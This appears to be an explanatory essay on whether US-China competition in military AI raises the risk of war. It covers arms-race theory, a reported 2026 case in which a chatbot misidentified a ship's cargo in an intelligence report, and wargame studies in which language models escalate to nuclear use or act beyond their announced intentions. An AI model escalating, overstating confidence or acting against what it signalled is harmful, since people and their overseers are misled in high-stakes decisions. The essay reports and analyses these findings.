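Spending on AI has grown faster, though from a low base. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is about 31 percent a year. These figures are hard to reconcile with the estimate of $5 billion for 2020, probably because there is no agreement on what to count. AI is harder to count than a rival's battleships because it is one component of a drone, a radar or a payroll system. Scharre later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI was still about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget, and called the rivalry an "adoption competition".

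Drones are the best candidate for an arms race. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks down the $53.6 billion that the Pentagon wants for uncrewed warfare in 2027. It would spend $16.9 billion on buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion on stopping enemy ones, $13.5 billion on supplying troops under attack and $4.3 billion on staff and institutions. Only $4.5 billion would go to "collaborative autonomy", the part that most clearly involves AI. Hegseth expects to have hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions later. If he gets them and China responds with a similar build-up, the two countries will be in a drone race by almost any definition.

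Money for AI software has been less secure. In June 2026 the White House sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request with no dedicated line for the software that the president had just ordered the military to adopt. Lackey (2026) complained about this in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. His company sells such software, so he has an interest in the complaint, but the omission is odd for a government in an AI arms race.

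Most scholars share Scharre's view that the competition as a whole is not an arms race. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found broad agreement on this, although the competition could include an arms race in military AI. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that people usually use the phrase "arms race" to press for more spending, criticise those in power or demand measures against a danger. In 2018, while senators were considering how to regulate Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg warned them that restrictions could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

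### Does weakness or fear cause wars?

Two countries can frighten each other into a war even if their military budgets grow by less than 10 percent a year. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two accounts of how arming affects the risk of war.

In the deterrence model, war starts when an aggressor thinks its opponent is too weak or too timid to resist. The standard example is the 1930s, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler until he no longer believed they would fight. The model's remedy is to arm early and show resolve. In the spiral model, neither side wants a war. Each arms because it can't be sure of the other's intentions, sees the other's response as proof of hostility, and arms again. People who hold this view usually point to Europe before 1914, and they recommend reassuring the other side.

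A government that reassures an aggressor like Hitler invites an attack, but threatening a frightened country makes it more frightened. The government therefore has to judge what its rival wants, which it often knows little about.

Taiwan is a hard case because both sides believe they are defending something. American officials see weapons on the island as a barrier to invasion. Chinese officials regard Taiwan as part of China, so they see the same weapons as support for permanent separation. China wants to change the status quo, as the deterrence model assumes, but it may also fear that others are changing it first.

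Charles Glaser, another political scientist, has pointed out that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself. A rival that expects to lose may decide not to attack. The harm comes if it arms in response and leaves both countries poorer and no safer. Scharre notes Glaser's conclusion that competing is sometimes the right choice even when the rival is sure to respond.

### How the PLA reads American AI

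The best-documented case of a spiral in military AI began in March 2016, when a computer program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The program, AlphaGo, was built by DeepMind, a London company that Google owned. Three days after the last game, an instructor at a Chinese army college published an article on how AI would change the rules of war.

*AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) reports that the PLA then held high-level seminars on the match. The PLA usually draws its lessons from other countries' wars. Its strategists concluded that AI could plan and choose among complex options well enough to help command an army. Some predicted a battlefield "singularity", when combat would become too fast for people to follow and keeping them in control would be a handicap. The strategists may have read too much into the result, because a Go player sees the whole board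 and knows the rules, which no commander does.

In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to measure the reaction to DeepMind's AlphaGo. The study used the synthetic control method, which combines cases an event did not affect into an artificial comparison and measures how far the real trend departs from it. Publications on military AI rose significantly after AlphaGo, which Xiao calls a "Sputnik moment" for China. More articles do not necessarily mean more weapons, and some of the writers may have been following a fashion. But Xiao also read the articles and found that the writers treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American power.

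*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the case of AlphaGo, which the Pentagon neither built nor used to threaten anyone, to warn that rivals may believe American AI companies and the US government are closer than they are. That belief is less mistaken now than it was in 2016. Hegseth wants commercial models in military use within 30 days of release, although his dispute with Anthropic shows that companies do not always comply with government demands.

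Chinese official statements blame Washington for the rivalry. The defence white paper of July 2019 said that the United States had "provoked and intensified competition among major countries". PLA writers are also open about wanting to overtake the United States. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 100 articles from 2024 and 2025 and quotes a professor at a PLA university who hopes AI will put China's forces a generation ahead of those of developed countries. A government would not need so large a lead if it only wanted to be safe.

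Wang and colleagues found that these articles paid little attention to the risk of escalation or of losing control of AI. Chinese officers may still discuss these risks in private, and some Chinese officials raised them earlier. In July 2018 Fu Ying, a senior member of China's legislature, called for cooperation to prevent AI from becoming a threat, according to CNAS (2019).

Each military also knows its own failures better than its rival's. CSET noted that Chinese experts were writing about obstacles to military AI while Americans were alarmed by China's progress. American analysts see the drones at a parade in Beijing but are less likely to see the data Chinese engineers lack. PLA officers probably read Hegseth's speeches without noticing the unfilled jobs in his AI office.

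### Attack, defence and telling them apart

In a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis argued that the danger of countries arming depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a country can tell its rival's offensive weapons from its defensive ones. Together, these two conditions produce four situations.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
| --- | --- | --- |
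| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous: countries that want only safety still threaten each other | Countries alarm each other, but both can be fairly safe |
| Weapons look different | Countries can spot an aggressor arming, but aggression may pay | Safest: countries can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

Whether AI favours attack or defence depends on the kind of conflict. In the Taiwan Strait it should mostly help the defence, because landing craft have nowhere to hide from drones and missiles. The war in Ukraine also suggests that drones make it harder to gather troops for an attack on land. In cyber operations, an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has not fixed. AI can help the defender find flaws first, as Anthropic's Mythos did, but only if the defender gets the better model before the attacker does.

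AI favours attack most clearly when it helps to find mobile missile launchers or dispersed ships, which survive by hiding. If software could find most of them within minutes, whoever fired first might destroy them before they could fire back. In Wayne Hughes's salvo model of naval combat, a weaker fleet can likewise win by being the first to attack effectively.

Offensive and defensive uses are harder to tell apart in AI than in older weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with a problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked identical from outside, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, but AI software gives off nothing comparable. A program that recognises ships could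 help Taiwan defend itself or help China blockade it, and an update could change the program's use overnight.

But a small quadcopter can't cross the Taiwan Strait, however good its software is, and a Chinese satellite can see roughly where its launchers are. Short-range weapons on Taiwan's coast therefore come close to Jervis's safest situation. Targeting software such as Maven, long-range drones and cyber tools are much closer to his most dangerous one. American secrecy makes this worse, because all the systems in the Pentagon's main drone group are classified, so Chinese planners have to guess what they are for.

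Defensive equipment can also support an attack. The kind of interceptor drone that would protect American bases would also protect a Chinese invasion fleet if its ships carried it.

The risk of war depends on what militaries believe about the balance between attack and defence, as well as on the real balance. In 1914 most European generals expected a quick victory for whoever attacked first, and the trenches soon proved them wrong. Both the US and Chinese militaries now talk as though AI favours attack. Hegseth has said that "speed dominates", and Wang and colleagues quote a Chinese major general who expects "instant kills". If both are wrong, each side would have more time in a crisis than it thinks, but might not use it.

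### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, put the spiral into mathematics. If *x* is one country's level of arms and *y* the other's, they change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The terms *ky* and *lx* represent fear, since each country adds arms in proportion to what the other has. The terms *ax* and *by* represent cost, because arms become harder to afford as a country accumulates more of them. The terms *g* and *h* represent grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even against an unarmed rival.

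Arms stop growing when both rates of change are zero. For two identical countries, this happens at x = g/(a − k). Suppose that a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 1. If k = l = 0.4, both countries settle at 1/(0.5 − 0.4) = 10 units of arms. If k = l = 0.6, fear has a stronger effect than cost, and they never settle. Starting from nothing, each country would have about 17 units after ten years and 191 after thirty.

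The countries settle only if *ab* is greater than *kl*. *ab* is 0.25, while *kl* is 0.16 in the calm case and 0.36 in the fearful one. If only one country becomes more fearful, so that k = 0.6 and l = 0.4, then *kl* is 0.24 and the countries still settle, but at 110 for the fearful country and 90 for the other, around ten times the level of the calm case. One country's restraint can therefore prevent a runaway race, but the race may still be very expensive.

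Richardson found that his equations matched European military spending in the few years before 1914. They fit the United States and China less well. American spending rose by only 11 percent between 2016 and 2025, so China's 62 percent rise is hard to explain as a strong reaction to it. Economic growth is a simpler explanation. If the response to AlphaGo is typical, the PLA reacts more to what American AI can do than to how much the United States spends on it.

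The equations treat all weapons alike, so a coastal mine causes as much fear as a bomber. Governments in the equations react automatically and never plan ahead or negotiate, and Richardson himself described the result as what would happen if people did not stop to think. The equations also include only two sides, whereas the United States also arms against Russia, and China against India. AI adds another complication, because civilian companies improve it without either military deciding to arm, and copying a program onto a thousand drones costs little more than copying it onto ten.

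Richardson's equations also leave out deterrence. In them, a country that disarms leads its rival to arm less and never tempts it to attack. The equations don't include war either. They can show when arms will keep growing, but finding out whether that growth leads to war requires historical evidence.

### Do arms races come before wars?

Wallace's 1979 study seemed to show that arms races make war more likely. He looked at 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those (82 percent) ended in war, compared with three of the other 71 (4 percent).

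Critics objected to how Wallace had counted wars. He treated each pair of countries as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied most of his wars, even though Germany's war with France in 1914 was hardly independent of its war with Russia. Paul Diehl measured arms races differently in 1983 and got a much weaker result. Only 25 percent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and about 77 percent of the wars had no such build-up before them. Susan Sample's later studies found that build-ups made war more likely between major powers before the Second World War but found no such effect after it, and nuclear weapons are one likely reason for the difference.

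Even a strong correlation would not show that arms races cause wars. Governments that expect a war buy weapons for it, so the threat of war may cause the arms race. A territorial dispute may also cause both, and China and the United States would have a dispute over Taiwan even without AI.

Wallace's method would also miss the successes of deterrence while counting its failures, because he started with disputes that had already become serious. If a build-up frightens an aggressor into leaving its neighbour alone, there is no dispute to record. Including every pair of rivals in every year helps, but researchers still can't observe the attack a government would have launched if its opponent had been weaker.

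The period since 1945 is the best guide to a conflict between two nuclear powers, and it includes very few wars between major powers of any kind. A long and costly arms race can end peacefully, as the one between the United States and the Soviet Union did, but it is impossible to tell from this period how much of that was luck.

### How competition could keep the peace

The best argument that AI competition lowers the risk of war is that it makes an invasion of Taiwan harder. US intelligence agencies say Chinese officials already see a high risk that an invasion would fail. If thousands of drones on the island raised that risk further, and Beijing knew about them, it would have a stronger reason to wait.

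AI could also prevent wars by giving governments better information. Some wars start because the two sides disagree about who would win. If software checks satellite pictures of every Chinese port each day, an invasion fleet can't gather unnoticed, and China loses much of the benefit of surprise. But AI could make other estimates worse, because analysts can't judge the quality of an algorithm from satellite pictures the way they can count ships. Each side might know exactly where the other's drones are and have little idea how well they would perform.

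Uncrewed weapons also put fewer soldiers in danger, which can make a clash easier to contain. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He would have been under far more pressure to go ahead if the aircraft had carried a crew.

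Others worry that governments will use force more readily if they risk fewer of their own people. A Chinese official quoted in the 2019 CNAS report said that AI "will lower the threshold of military action" for this reason. Shooting down a drone is less serious than shooting down a piloted aircraft, so countries may do it more often. The result could be more small clashes, each less likely to escalate. For Taiwan, the effect on deterrence probably matters more, because China would still have to send troops to occupy the island.

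### How competition could start a war

Rivals in a hurry may field weapons before they have tested them properly. Scharre's earlier article, *Killer Apps* (CNAS, 2019), called this a greater danger than falling behind. His 2021 article gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. In April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 Marines.

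The Osprey's developers were rushing to meet a funding deadline, and no foreign rival was about to field a similar aircraft. Militaries cut corners even without an arms race, so ending the competition would not stop them. But competition gives officials a better excuse to do so, and Hegseth has told them to treat delay as the larger risk. An untested system could also fail in a crisis and attack something its commanders did not intend to hit.

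In a mathematical model of technology races that Hatz describes, investing in safety can make a race more dangerous, because it encourages countries to deploy less mature systems sooner. The model also suggests that races between closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, since a small shortcut could put either one ahead. This may apply to the United States and China, whose AI models are a few months apart.

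Secrecy pushes both sides towards worst-case assumptions. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was actually ahead, but it built many more missiles before it was sure. Spy satellites could check the missile gap, but they cannot show how good a PLA targeting model is, so a mistaken belief about it could last much longer. Officials also have an incentive to overestimate a rival, because doing so usually brings them a larger budget, while underestimating it exposes them to blame after a defeat.

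The most serious danger is the temptation to strike early. In a crisis, a commander who thinks the enemy's AI can find most of his launchers may want to fire them before he loses them. The enemy knows this and has a reason to fire even sooner, so a war could start even if neither side wants one. Governments can reduce the danger by building forces that would survive a first strike, such as many small launchers in different places, but these forces become more vulnerable as AI gets better at finding launchers.

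A government may also attack because it expects to be weaker later. Patell and Guest worry that far more powerful AI could create this incentive, but ordinary drones could have a similar effect. Taiwan aims to mass-produce drones by 2028, and China wants to be ready for a war over the island by 2027. If Beijing decided that it had to use force, it might prefer to do so before the drones arrived. US intelligence agencies see no current plan to invade in 2027, but this risk still favours putting short-range defences on the island quickly, because a long, well-advertised build-up would give China both a reason to attack and the time to do it.

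## How could AI turn a crisis into a war by mistake?

A war can also begin because someone acts on false information. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report described its cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had written the report with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

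A mistaken war would be more likely to start with people trusting a false report they have little time to check than with a machine opening fire by itself. Experiments in which language models play national leaders have produced more alarming results, but those results depend too heavily on the instructions and the scoring to predict what a government using AI would do. An error would be most dangerous in nuclear warning, where leaders might have only minutes to find it.

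### What happened with the Chinese ship

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out CNN's account. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The system combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence.

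Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were in the air. Officials looked into the report only just before the operation, according to CNN's article as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that AI had helped generate the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board, and they called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

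The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, so the story depends on the four sources. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The summary in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification of the cargo to the analyst, while CNN's text attributes it to the chatbot. Both are fair, since the chatbot gave the wrong answer and the analyst passed it on. It is unclear whether the chatbot invented the cargo, misread a term in the manifest or confused two ships.

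American intelligence made a very similar mistake in 1993, long before chatbots, when the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such cargo. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot, so "almost started a war" may overstate the danger in 2026. However, diplomats had weeks to arrange an inspection of the *Yinhe*, whereas in 2026 armed Americans were about to board.

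A person caught the error by going back to the underlying intelligence before acting on the report. This may have been partly luck. According to Schuler, different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different AI systems and safety procedures, and they have no single standard for verifying AI output. An interception at sea also takes time to organise, which gave officials a chance to ask questions.

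The danger was already well known. In 2024 the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, advised treating generative AI as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up (Fortune, 2024). Thousands of analysts were then using Osiris, a CIA system that worked only with unclassified material. The system in the ship case also drew on classified intercepts, which may have made its answer seem better supported than it was.

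### Why people believe a wrong answer

A language model writes equally fluent text whether or not the evidence supports it. A human analyst who isn't sure about a cargo will usually write "possibly" or "we assess with low confidence", so the next reader knows to be careful. If the model leaves those words out, the next reader won't see the doubt. In the ship case, the analyst's second use of AI made the claim look more reliable but added no evidence.

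Checks also lose value when they depend on each other. Suppose two officers each miss one false report in ten. If both examine the original intercepts separately, they will both miss only about one false report in 100. If the second officer reads only the first officer's finished report, it may contain nothing suspicious, and close to one false report in ten will get through.

Automation bias, which may have played a part in the Minab school strike, can lead a person to follow bad advice from a machine or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew had very little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

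Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn varied how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

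People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. This is worrying for a military that has offered chatbots to three million people, because a short introductory course could move many of them from distrusting AI to trusting it too much. But the participants were ordinary members of the public, and their mistakes put no lives at risk. Trained officers might be more careful, although the Patriot case suggests that training can also make the bias worse.

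Time pressure makes all of this more dangerous. The officials in the ship case could stop an operation that was still getting under way, but the Patriot crew could not call back a missile. If AI shortens the time between a detection and an order, commanders can use the time saved for checking or act sooner. Hegseth's instruction to treat delay as the greater risk encourages them to act sooner.

### Machines that react to each other

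In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon offered the same textbook about flies, and each let a program set its price. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times its rival's, perhaps because its owner planned to buy the book from the first seller and resell it at a profit. Each rule made sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 in every round, until one copy cost more than $23 million. At that rate, the price of a $100 book reaches $23 million in 52 rounds.

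Military systems could get into a similar loop. For example, Chinese patrol drones might move closer whenever American ones do, while American drones turn on their targeting radars whenever a Chinese drone comes within a certain distance. Within minutes, both sides could have radars locked on and weapons ready, even though neither had ordered an attack. Stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but the American and Chinese militaries have no shared mechanism to halt both sides' drones.

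*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game set in East Asia in the near future. Human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems and could change how much freedom the machines had. To show that they were serious, some players gave their machines more freedom, as a government might put its forces on alert. The speed of the machines then led to escalation that nobody had intended.

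This was one exploratory game with invented technology, so it shows that such an escalation is possible but not how likely it is. RAND's conclusion about signals is probably more useful. The team expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals countries send in a crisis, especially those meant to calm it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, for example, President Kennedy let a Soviet tanker through the American blockade to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more time. A person could recognise this as restraint, but software that measures how well a blockade is working might record it as a failure.

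Uncrewed weapons also make signals less clear. A navy that sends a warship with 300 sailors into a disputed area shows that it accepts a serious risk. Sending a drone risks less and so shows less determination, and a rival could go further against it than against the warship. The RAND team concluded that crewed systems may deter better.

### Language models as national leaders

The first widely discussed experiment of this kind was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. They put a language model in charge of each of eight invented countries for 14 turns. They tested five models, all now obsolete: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an untuned version of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, some built up arms against each other, and a few runs ended in nuclear use.

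Rivera's study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison the same year in *Human vs. Machine*. They had 214 national security experts play teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and then asked versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive. The character assigned to the simulated players made little difference, so a team of "pacifists" behaved much like a team of "sociopaths". When the models wrote out the discussions between advisers, the advisers hardly ever disagreed.

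Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran a tournament between newer models for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital.

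In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the part of the scale that starts with a limited nuclear strike. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, but that part of the scale also includes two threats that involve no strike. Payne counts only three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so a nuclear weapon was probably used in at least 17 games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and only one of these wars, started by Gemini, was deliberate.

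The other two all-out wars were accidents. When a model took a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating the action by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. At 10 percent a turn, a country that spends ten turns at that level has a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into an attack on cities. Its opponent, Gemini, had expected a conventional mobilisation because GPT-5.2 had so often threatened more than it carried out.

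Other signals also failed. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but once a crisis approached nuclear use, it went beyond its announcements 60 to 70 percent of the time. Its opponents saw this in their records but did not adjust. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time.

### How the prompt and the scoring shape the result

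The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side won outright once it was far enough ahead. The models did not see the numbers assigned to the actions, but they saw territory change hands. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne finds this alarming, though under these rules a concession could only help the opponent. In the real Cuban Missile Crisis, both leaders gained by making concessions, because both countries survived.

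The instructions pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, each leader was told that failing to act first "means certain destruction". In another, defeat would mean the end of the regime, and the instructions said that "all options must be considered". These scenarios also had deadlines, which seemed to greatly change GPT-5.2's behaviour. Without a deadline, it was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models, but it won six of eight when there was a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain all of the change.

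In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a study from CSIS and the company Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to choose from fixed options in 151 situations written by experts. They varied which country the model advised and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to every model five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 situations about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

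The answers also varied from run to run. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may be reasonable, because nuclear powers have different strategies. They did not ask human experts the same questions, so it is unclear whether experts would have been more consistent.

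The language a model reasons in can matter as much as the situation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models that they were advising a player in a strategy game who was expected to win. The models could launch a nuclear strike on an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent. Touchent did not test Chinese, the language PLA staff would presumably use.

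GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | Reached the level of limited nuclear use in 1 of 6 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself |
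| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a nuclear power that must be ahead by a fixed turn | Reached that level in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Win a game against an opponent that can't retaliate | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |

Part of the difference arises because one study counted games and another counted single answers. A model with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon each turn would do so at least once in 26 percent of 15-turn games. But the counting method can't explain the whole gap between 2 percent and nearly 100 percent. Touchent designed the prompt so that a nuclear strike was the winning move and left out any mention of the people it would kill, so a model that launched was also following instructions.

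None of these figures is a good estimate of what a government's AI adviser would recommend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models with GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which may behave differently. A military would also add its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately. The experiments do support the more modest conclusion that an officer could get opposite advice by rewording a question or asking it again, and that an officer who asked only once would not know this.

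### Nuclear warning and command

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a president making the final decision relies on information that other people and machines have already processed, so AI could still affect that decision at several points.

| Task | How AI could help | How it could go wrong |
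| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | Compare satellite and radar data within seconds | Classify something harmless as a missile |
| Tracking enemy launchers | Follow mobile missiles at night and through cloud | Make the other side fear losing its missiles |
| Advising leaders | Set out options and their likely effects | Omit a good option or make a threat seem routine |
| Sending orders | Route messages around damaged links | Give hackers another way in |
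| Launching | Guarantee retaliation if the leaders are dead | Retaliate for an attack that never happened |

Early-warning systems have a history of false alarms. In November 1979, computers at the American air-defence headquarters displayed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a malfunction.

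Petrov had no data on what a real American attack looked like, and neither would an AI system. Its developers would have to train it on tests, exercises and simulations, which might not include conditions like the unusual sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm. It might still make fewer mistakes than the Soviet software did. But when real attacks are extremely rare, most alarms will be false, even from an excellent system. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm one day in 10,000. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack. A system with a tenth as many false alarms would still raise ten for every real attack.

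A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States. The Pentagon thinks China is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning, before the incoming ones land, as the United States and Russia already can. If both sides could do this, a false alarm on either side could start a nuclear war.

Targeting software could cause a nuclear crisis even if no warning system used AI. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the launcher looks the same in both cases. In a war over Taiwan, the United States might use AI to find and destroy DF-26s that threatened its ships. Chinese leaders could then conclude that the Americans were trying to destroy their nuclear forces. This could happen even if the software identified every launcher correctly, because it couldn't determine which type of warhead each one carried.

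### Would an automated threat be believed?

One reason to automate a nuclear launch is to frighten an opponent. Governments often doubt nuclear threats, because carrying one out could be suicidal. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A leader could try to make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, by handing the launch decision to a machine.

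Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). They gave British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and makes a nuclear threat. In some versions a person would carry out the threat, and in others an automated system would. The automated threat could seem more credible and make people more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz present this as a danger because it gives an aggressor a reason to build such a system.

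The survey is a limited test because its participants did not have to decide while missiles were on alert. It also tested only whether a threat works once, but the machine would stay switched on after the crisis and could malfunction at any time. If the chance of a mistaken launch were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one over 20 years would be about 18 percent. If China and the United States both built such machines, neither could back down to avoid a war.

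### How AI could prevent a mistaken war

People also misread good data, and software could catch some of their errors. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's computer records showed that it was climbing. A program that compared the crew's reports with the radar data might have warned the captain in time.

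AI could also give leaders more time. In the 1979 false alarm, officers had to contact the people running the radars and satellites. If that took six minutes and software could do it in one, the president would have five more of the about 30 minutes to decide. An AI system might also detect that the supposed attack matched a stored training exercise. Governments would benefit only if they spent the extra minutes checking the warning and did not set an earlier deadline for the decision.

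Officials can deal with unstable answers more easily if they expect them. An analyst could ask a model the same question five times in seconds and treat any disagreement as a warning. Consistent answers could still be wrong. Of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested, Gemini was the most consistent in the escalation scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

A better check on the Chinese ship would have been to give the original intercepts and manifest to a second analyst, or to another company's model, without the first answer. Two models with similar training may share some mistakes, but using a second one would still be safer than having the same chatbot write up its own conclusion. The military could also require every report to link each claim to its source document and to disclose whether AI helped write it. With that disclosure, the officials who stopped the boarding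 would have known about the chatbot's role from the start instead of discovering it at the last moment.

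## Could far more advanced AI give one country a decisive advantage?

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship could still recognise the chatbot's mistake. People may find it harder to recognise the mistakes of a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some strategists think the first country to build one could disarm or dominate all the others.

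A long lead in such AI could decide a conventional war, perhaps including one over Taiwan. It is much less likely to let the United States or China disarm the other, because the attacker would have to destroy almost all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once, without a rehearsal. But fear of being disarmed could start a war even if neither country is able to disarm the other.

### Why a small lead might grow

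Patell and Guest use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a country's ability to get the outcomes it wants in every area of power, and to keep that position indefinitely. American models lead Chinese ones by only about seven months, so the claim that AI could give the United States this advantage depends on the lead growing.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI that does AI research might give one country a decisive advantage. Suppose an AI can do first-rate AI research 100 times as fast as a person, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take a year. A country that reached this point seven months before its rival would make as much progress in those seven months as would take 70 months at today's pace.

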